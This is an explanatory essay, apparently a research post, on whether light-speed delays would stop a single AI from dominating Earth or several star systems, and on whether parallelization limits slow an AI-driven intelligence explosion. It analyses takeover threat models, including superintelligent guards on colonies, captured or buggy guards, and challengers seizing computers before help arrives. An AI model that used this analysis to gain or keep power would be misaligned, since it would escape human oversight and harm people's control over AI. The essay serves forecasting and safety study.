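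Fast financial markets suggest that a system can hold together across long distances if all its parts react quickly. When related prices in Chicago and New York briefly diverge, traders who profit from the difference soon remove it. But no single authority directs the market, so this is better evidence that distant parts can stay coordinated than that one authority can control them.

### One authority with many local enforcers

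Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires one highest authority, and a tightly connected mind is only one way to provide it. He suggests that a singleton could also arise if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code favoured its followers and so gave everyone else a reason to adopt it. A superintelligent singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost invisible in daily life.

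A singleton of this kind would need all its parts to agree on the basic rules and on who may change them. Both could stay fixed for long periods, so the parts could make most decisions locally. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have tended to organise on ever larger scales.

Distance limits rule by central command. Torres, a writer on existential risk, argued in Nautilus in 2018 that no cosmic government could keep order from the top down, comparing it to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery. Forethought accepts that punishment from far away would come too late, but concludes that "swift justice must be local".

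It proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every spacecraft that leaves to found a colony. The guard would keep a decisive strategic advantage within the colony, watch for dangerous industrial projects and new AIs, and stop any further spacecraft from leaving without a copy of the guard. It would enforce a short list of rules and otherwise let the colonists govern themselves. The guards would be fixed policies backed by force, though legitimate authorities could send them updates. The arrangement could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though the guards would never think together.

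Distance also hampers the ruler's opponents. Rebels on Earth and Mars would have to wait for each other's messages, and a rebel on Mars couldn't quickly use computers on Earth. If the local guard has the same hardware as the rebel and more resources, the rebel gains nothing from being far from the capital.

### Compact rivals, captured guards and shared bugs

A compact rival may still be more efficient than a ruler spread over a large region. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an expanding "empire-state" with a compact "city-state" that focuses on using its resources well. He argues that beyond some size, latency, limited bandwidth and noise make expansion inefficient. He also mentions that efficient city-states might contain the expansion of would-be empire-builders.

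Ćirković calls both models oversimplified, and his case rests largely on what advanced civilisations would want. Several of Cannell's readers raised an objection that also applies here. If most minds preferred to stay small, a single mind that wanted to expand could claim the resources the others left unused. An empire could also match a local rival's reaction time by installing a compact unit at each site, but it would have to rely on that unit when the centre could not supervise it.

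Local units might change their behaviour as they encounter different situations, as Vaid's agents did, or an opponent might take control of them. Forethought also recognises that a single bug could disable or corrupt all the guards if they share one design, but that using different designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Guards that fail independently must be extremely reliable to prevent any failure across many colonies. Suppose each colony has one guard, with a one-in-a-million chance of ever failing. With a thousand colonies, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1%. With a million colonies it is 63%, and with 100 billion, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, about 100,000 guards would fail. If the guards were identical and could fail only because of a shared flaw, the chance of any failure would stay at one in a million, but a failure would affect every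 guard.

Nearby guards might contain a single rebellion, although they would have little warning of a fast attack. If rebels ten light-years away launched spacecraft at 90% of the speed of light, news of the launch would arrive about 13 months before the spacecraft did. At 99%, the warning would be about five weeks. A well-prepared superintelligence could do a lot in five weeks, but the local guard would have to give the order to act.

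Updating the guards' rules creates another risk, because a rebel may be able to forge or manipulate an update if the guards accept new rules easily, but the guards may go on enforcing a mistake if they resist change. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow set of rules.

### A challenge at three distances

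To see the effect of distance, suppose a central authority on Earth faces a challenger on the far side of the planet, on Mars, or near Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, 4.25 light-years away. Assume that local sensors notice the challenge at once and the authority needs no time to decide.

| Challenger's location | News reaches the authority | Its order arrives | Outside force arrives |
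|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | About an hour |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 7 months to nearly 3 years |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 8.5 years | 21 years |

The table's message times on Earth assume fibre, and the hour for outside force assumes a rocket ready to launch. The Mars figure assumes a seven-month flight on a conventional spacecraft. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) notes that deliveries from Earth to Mars could take place about every 26 months, when the planets are closest. The figure for Proxima Centauri assumes a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light, which nobody has built. A superintelligence might build faster ships, but even one travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive more than eight years after the challenge began.

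Whether these times are short enough depends on the challenge. Suppose the challenger needs one minute to seize the local computers through a software flaw. On Earth, the authority's order to disconnect them would arrive with more than 59 seconds to spare, but on Mars the challenger would finish before the authority heard of the attempt.

Suppose the challenger needs two years to build factories and weapons. The authority has time to respond anywhere on Earth. It can also respond in time on Mars by sending an order, if somebody there will carry it out. If the challenger has already captured the local guards, the authority has to send a ship, and a challenger who begins just after a launch window closes has about 33 months before the ship arrives. At Proxima Centauri, the challenger finishes more than two years before the authority even learns of the project.

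If a project at Proxima Centauri took 15 years, an order could arrive before it finished, but a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed could not. Losing the local guards would delay the authority's response by an hour on Earth, months or years on Mars, and more than a decade at the nearest star. If the guards stay loyal and stronger than the challenger, none of the delays in the table matters, because the guards can act without an order.

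Faster thinking would speed up some challenges to a dominant AI much more than others. A challenger that thought a million times faster might find a software flaw almost immediately, but it would still need time to build factories. Takahashi lists the constraint on updating physical infrastructure as an obstacle to self-improvement, and the same constraint would give the dominant AI more time to respond.

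The assumption of instant detection is generous, especially on Earth. An authority might take days to discover a secret data centre, which makes the signal's travel time of 0.1 seconds negligible. Secrecy would probably help a rival on Earth much more than distance would.

### When distance helps the ruler, and when it helps rivals

A ruler needs more force when its sites cannot help each other in time. Suppose a challenger can gather r units of force at any one of N sites before outside help arrives. The ruler must then keep more than r units at every site, which adds up to more than N × r. If help can arrive from anywhere in time, a total of just over r may be enough. Being the stronger side at each site therefore matters more than the ruler's total force.

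An AI that became dominant on Earth before anyone settled elsewhere could meet this condition fairly easily, because each new colony would start with a guard in control. Distance would then make it harder for rebels in different colonies to combine. But if several powerful agents settled distant places first, a would-be ruler would have to conquer each of them.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković's reply to Torres, estimates that defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, logistics and concentrating their forces, which is a reason to expect such conquests to fail. If so, distance would protect both established rivals and successful rebels from an AI seeking sole dominance.

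The same reply treats delays of minutes or hours as trivial and compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires. That is reasonable for long-lived beings that think at human speed. For minds a million times faster, even a one-way message to Mars could take 40 subjective years. The comparison would then hold only if their goals and surroundings changed slowly.

On Earth, distance is weak evidence against a single dominant AI. A delay of a fifth of a second could decide a fight over particular computers between equally fast AIs, but most steps towards lasting control of a planet involve factories, energy and people, and take far longer. The size of an AI's lead, how quickly others can copy it and how well it can detect hidden rivals matter more than distance. Across multiple star systems, a single dominant AI is much less likely unless it forms before rivals spread out and its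 local guards stay reliable without supervision.

A singleton that doubted its guards could choose not to expand. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a strong world government might ban interstellar colonisation, because a single lasting failure to control a colony could undo all its successes elsewhere. In that case distance would limit how far the singleton spread, but would not stop it from ruling at home.

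## Do the limits slow an intelligence explosion?

Distance gives an AI's rivals on Earth little protection, so it matters a great deal how quickly a leading AI could extend its lead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that needs no new chips. Better software lets a developer run more and better AI researchers, which then improve the software again. Once AI matches top human researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers, whereas leading developers now employ thousands of people.

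All those AI researchers would work in parallel, and the agent teams of 2026 often gained little from extra members. A model of takeoff speed therefore needs separate estimates of how much research speeds up with more workers and with faster ones.

### More workers or faster ones

Economists often write the rate of progress as

g = c × N^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of the technology, in this case AI software, and g is its annual growth rate. N is the number of researchers and c is a constant. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ usually lies between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. If λ were 0.75, doubling them would make progress 1.68 times as fast, and if it were 0.4, 1.32 times as fast.

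If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers adds a million AI copies, each as able and as fast as a human colleague, its workforce grows about a thousandfold. Progress becomes 178 times as fast if λ is 0.75, and 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4. If the laboratory could instead make its original researchers do everything a thousand times faster, including their experiments, progress would be 1,000 times as fast, because they would do the same work in the same order in a thousandth of the time.

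The parallelization penalty is the factor by which research progress falls short when effort is added as more simultaneous workers rather than faster ones. In this example, it is about 6 at the higher value of the exponent λ and 63 at the lower one. Both values are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of λ for AI research.

The penalty matters more for how fast an explosion would go than for whether it happens. Let A be the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run. Once AI does all the research, N grows at the same rate as A, and progress speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, r. When progress is steady, r also equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of N, so economists can estimate r from historical data without knowing λ.

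Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the equation above, halving λ while keeping r and the starting pace the same doubles the time a tenfold rise takes, for example from 1.5 years to three.

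### A ceiling on useful researchers

With λ at 0.4, the equation implies that a workforce 200 trillion times as large could do a year's research in a minute, even though many single experiments take longer than that. Diminishing returns mean that speeding up research takes a disproportionately larger workforce, but the equation sets no upper limit on speed.

Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers cannot plausibly speed up R&D without limit. Trammell's example is a team trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

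A company can double its output by building a second identical factory, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the ideas in the first paper. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different tasks and combine the results.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the standard model:

useful research effort = the smaller of R and P

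R is the total research effort available, and P is the amount that can be used at once with current "parallelization technology", which includes any tool or method for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would raise P, because engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell counts Anthropic's agent teams as another example of parallelization technology.

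The ceiling could go unnoticed for years. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI researchers and tools that would let a million work usefully. Each year, the number of researchers grows tenfold and the number the tools can support triples. After three years, there are 10 million researchers and the tools can support 27 million, so the ceiling has had no effect. After four years, there are 100 million researchers, but the tools can support only 81 million. From then on, useful effort only triples each year, however many researchers the developer runs.

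What happens to an intelligence explosion depends on how fast P grows:

- If P keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds and the explosion goes ahead as before.
- If P grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If P grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

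Trammell gives two reasons why P is finite for AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain long serial chains of calculations. More chips let a developer run more of these chains side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, speeds up any one chain. Second, AI researchers must avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. They should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their experiment logs. He expects this to bring a large one-time jump in P, but P would remain finite.

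Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and that parallelization will not necessarily even delay one. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies. Each copy could develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and developers could make copies differ from one another more than human colleagues do. At present they differ much less, which Trammell considers a severe limitation. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

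The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured P or how fast it grows. Trammell believes that the shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, past growth rates can give a good estimate of r but contain almost no information about the ceiling. Forecasts based on those rates assume that the ceiling will stay out of reach even when the number of researchers grows far faster than it ever has.

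### Does extra speed become extra ability?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) expects much less from extra copies. He distinguishes between speed and intelligence. A large team can get through many problems sooner, but it helps much less with problems too hard for a single agent. He finds that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow, and may stop altogether.

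Naam compares the gains from adding agents in experiments with the gains assumed in studies of an intelligence explosion. He plots both, scaling each curve so that the improvement from one agent to ten equals one unit. He draws the curves up to 100 agents, then extends them to a billion, where the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the experiments.

The statistics of separate attempts show how such a gap can arise. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the average attempt, and the best of a billion is about 6 better, only four times as much. If progress instead grows as N^0.4, going from one to a billion gains about 2,600 times as much as going from one to ten.

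But the bell-curve calculation gives the score on a fixed problem, while takeoff models describe how fast a whole field advances. Research also accumulates, so if a thousand copies did ten years of work in one year, they would end the year with whatever ten years of work can produce, including AI with abilities that none of them had at the start. Extra speed would then become extra ability, unless the next advance needed an idea that no copy could reach however long it worked. Naam treats whether teams can produce such conceptual breakthroughs as an open question, and a harder one than the rest.

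Extending the curves to a billion agents is also risky. Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100, so the shape of the curve depends on how the agents are organized. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that better ways to parallelize could change his conclusion. He has also made predictions about newly released Anthropic data, which he treats as a natural experiment, a comparison that arises without a researcher arranging it.

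One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where each researcher used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured research effort and experiments measured progress, this would imply a power of only about 0.1, far below the values in the worked example. Neither assumption is safe. Experiments also need chips, so a chip shortage could produce the same figures even if the agents were perfectly coordinated. The extra tokens might also have gone into designing better experiments rather than running more of them.

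Naam (2026) estimated in an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That is hard to reconcile with Ho and Whitfill's values of r, which imply a loop that more than sustains itself. The results may differ partly because Naam fits his estimate to data from current laboratories, where people still do much of the work, while r above 1 leads to acceleration only after AI has taken over all of it. Naam expects very rapid progress with or without a self-sustaining loop, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

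### Faster steps and better divisions

If 5% of a task must be done serially, Amdahl's law caps the speedup from extra processors at 20 times. If every step also runs 50 times faster, the cap rises to 1,000 times. Suppose a research project would take one human-speed researcher 20 months, including one month of serial work. Unlimited copies of that researcher would still need a month at the same speed, but only about 15 hours if they worked 50 times faster.

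This reply depends on every serial step getting faster. If six days of the serial month are spent waiting for a physical process that faster copies can't shorten, the 50-times-faster copies still need about six and a half days to do the month's work, and the overall speedup falls from 1,000 to about 93.

A fixed set of chips can usually run either many slow copies or fewer fast ones. If making each copy ten times faster meant running only a hundredth as many, the change would multiply the rate of progress by 10/100^λ. Research would go about 1.6 times as fast at λ = 0.4, but less than a third as fast at λ = 0.75. A severe parallelization penalty (a low λ) therefore gives developers a reason to run fewer, faster copies, which would reduce the penalty's effect.

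The speed of light would hardly slow such researchers. At 50 times human speed, a message through fibre to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take ten seconds, less time than many people wait for a colleague to answer a question. At a million times human speed, closely related work would have to stay in one building, but laboratories could mostly arrange that because each project needs only a small part of the workforce.

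Researchers can also reduce the serial fraction. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time. Training one on a 1,000-word passage took about 1,000 sequential steps. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, process all the words of a training passage at once. That change removed a serial bottleneck that might have looked permanent and made much larger training runs practical. More capable AI researchers might find other such changes. Epoch AI also expects training in teamwork, which would raise the ceiling in Trammell's model.

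Better ways to divide research may not come soon enough. Finding them is itself a research problem, and Trammell expects it to have its own limits on parallel work. In his terms, the reply succeeds if P grows about as fast as the number of researchers, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, answers an argument by Naam that creating a more intelligent mind is disproportionately hard. In one of Naam's examples, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so the improvement would stop.

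Gwern objects that this calculation holds computing resources fixed, and that an AI rarely needs a perfect answer to a hard problem. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, for example, becomes intractable as the number of cities grows, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An AI could also change a problem to suit its strengths, much as warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that robots can track their position.

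These are good reasons to doubt that steep scaling keeps AI weak, but they are less helpful for predicting how quickly AI will improve. A developer that needs a thousand times as much computing for the next improvement may well get it, but only after someone builds the chips. Even an approximate answer takes several rounds of testing if each round depends on the last.

### Delays that perfect coordination would not remove

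If every AI researcher instantly knew everything the others knew and never duplicated their work, any remaining delay could not be due to a failure of coordination.

| Cause of delay | With perfect, instant coordination | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work and conflicting changes | Disappears | Better tools, or agents trained to cooperate |
| Messages between distant sites | Disappears | Keeping related work in one place |
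| Steps that need an earlier result | Remains | Faster thinking, or a new way to divide the problem |
| Too few chips for experiments | Remains | More chips, or experiments that need less computing |
| Long training runs | Remains | Faster chips and more efficient training |
| Building chips and factories | Remains | Faster manufacturing and construction |

Only the delays in the top two rows come from coordination. Steps that need an earlier result make up the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. The delays in the bottom three rows would slow a single brilliant researcher as much as they would slow a million copies of that researcher.

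A software-driven explosion avoids the wait for new factories, since it relies on existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether two other constraints could stop it. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought concludes that both would slow progress but that plausible workarounds exist, because better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs and shorten training.

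Forethought estimates that the efficiency of training and running language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a training run that now takes 13 weeks would take just over three weeks a year later to reach the same level of ability on the same chips. Those chips could also run four times as many experiments of a given kind at once. If AI researchers raised the rate of improvement, training times would shrink faster. But a developer that wants a more capable model may use the efficiency gains for a bigger training run, which would still take a long time.

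Chan and colleagues are less confident about chips. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They might have to, because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and they might get better at it. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled. They also found no direct evidence on how much progress would be slowed by long training runs, which can take three months or more. One possible workaround is to keep improving the same model after its main training run instead of starting again.

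A shortage of chips can look just like a parallelization penalty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour alone makes progress only 45 times as fast, but a thousandfold increase in both labour and computing power makes it 1,000 times as fast. The formula therefore contains no parallelization penalty. Labour's exponent is below one here because extra researchers have to share the same chips, however well they cooperate.

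The worked example can include both effects by first using λ to calculate how much useful labour the extra workers provide. The table shows how much faster research would go if a laboratory's total thinking grew a thousandfold.

| How the extra thinking arrives | If computing power for experiments grows to match useful labour | If computing power stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More workers, λ = 0.4 | 16 times | 5 times |
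| More workers, λ = 0.75 | 178 times | 17 times |
| Researchers who think 1,000 times faster | 1,000 times | 45 times |

The last row has no parallelization penalty, and the shortage of chips alone cuts the speedup from 1,000 to 45. With λ at 0.4, imperfect parallel work cuts it further, to about 5. These figures overstate the combined effect if Greenblatt's 0.55 already includes some of the penalty. Even so, they show how easily someone could mistake a shortage of chips for poor coordination. A study that adds agents without adding chips cannot separate the two effects.

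Tasks that AI cannot yet do also cause delay. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models AI's effect on a field in terms of the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. At AI companies, for example, faster coding can bring only a limited gain if other work is a strict bottleneck, as Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, observes. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would at most double what the researcher finishes. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The limit would disappear if AI took over the remaining work too, so it may apply more to the approach to full automation than to what follows.

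### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed more than eleven weeks of work at the company, provides some evidence from inside a leading developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

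METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

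METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the computing power used for research, including experiments, explains much more. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips. He calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to below half. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if research chips stay fixed, but twice as much if the chips double too.

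The result does weaken one of Naam's claims. His September essay included the heading "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration", but METR's estimate six weeks later indicates that there had been some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks this explanation fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

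But a doubling is very weak evidence about the parallelization penalty. Doubling the pace would take 2.5 times as many equally capable workers at λ = 0.75 and 5.7 times as many at λ = 0.4. METR estimated the pace of improvement, but the published figures do not show how many human researchers' worth of parallel work the AI supplied. The same doubling could have come from copies that were faster or had better ideas. A doubling is also well short of the speedups at which a cap of 20 would matter, so Naam and Forethought could both accept the estimate without changing their views of what a million copies would do.

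It is also a measurement of success on tasks with clear answers, which are easier to divide up and check than open-ended research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a ceiling just above the current pace. However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how closely METR examined coordination between agents or how much room for growth it found.

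Trammell proposes a more direct test of the disagreement. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. They could see when extra agents began to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools postponed that point. Running every group twice, once with a fixed set of chips and once with extra chips for each new agent, would help separate poor coordination from a shortage of computing power.
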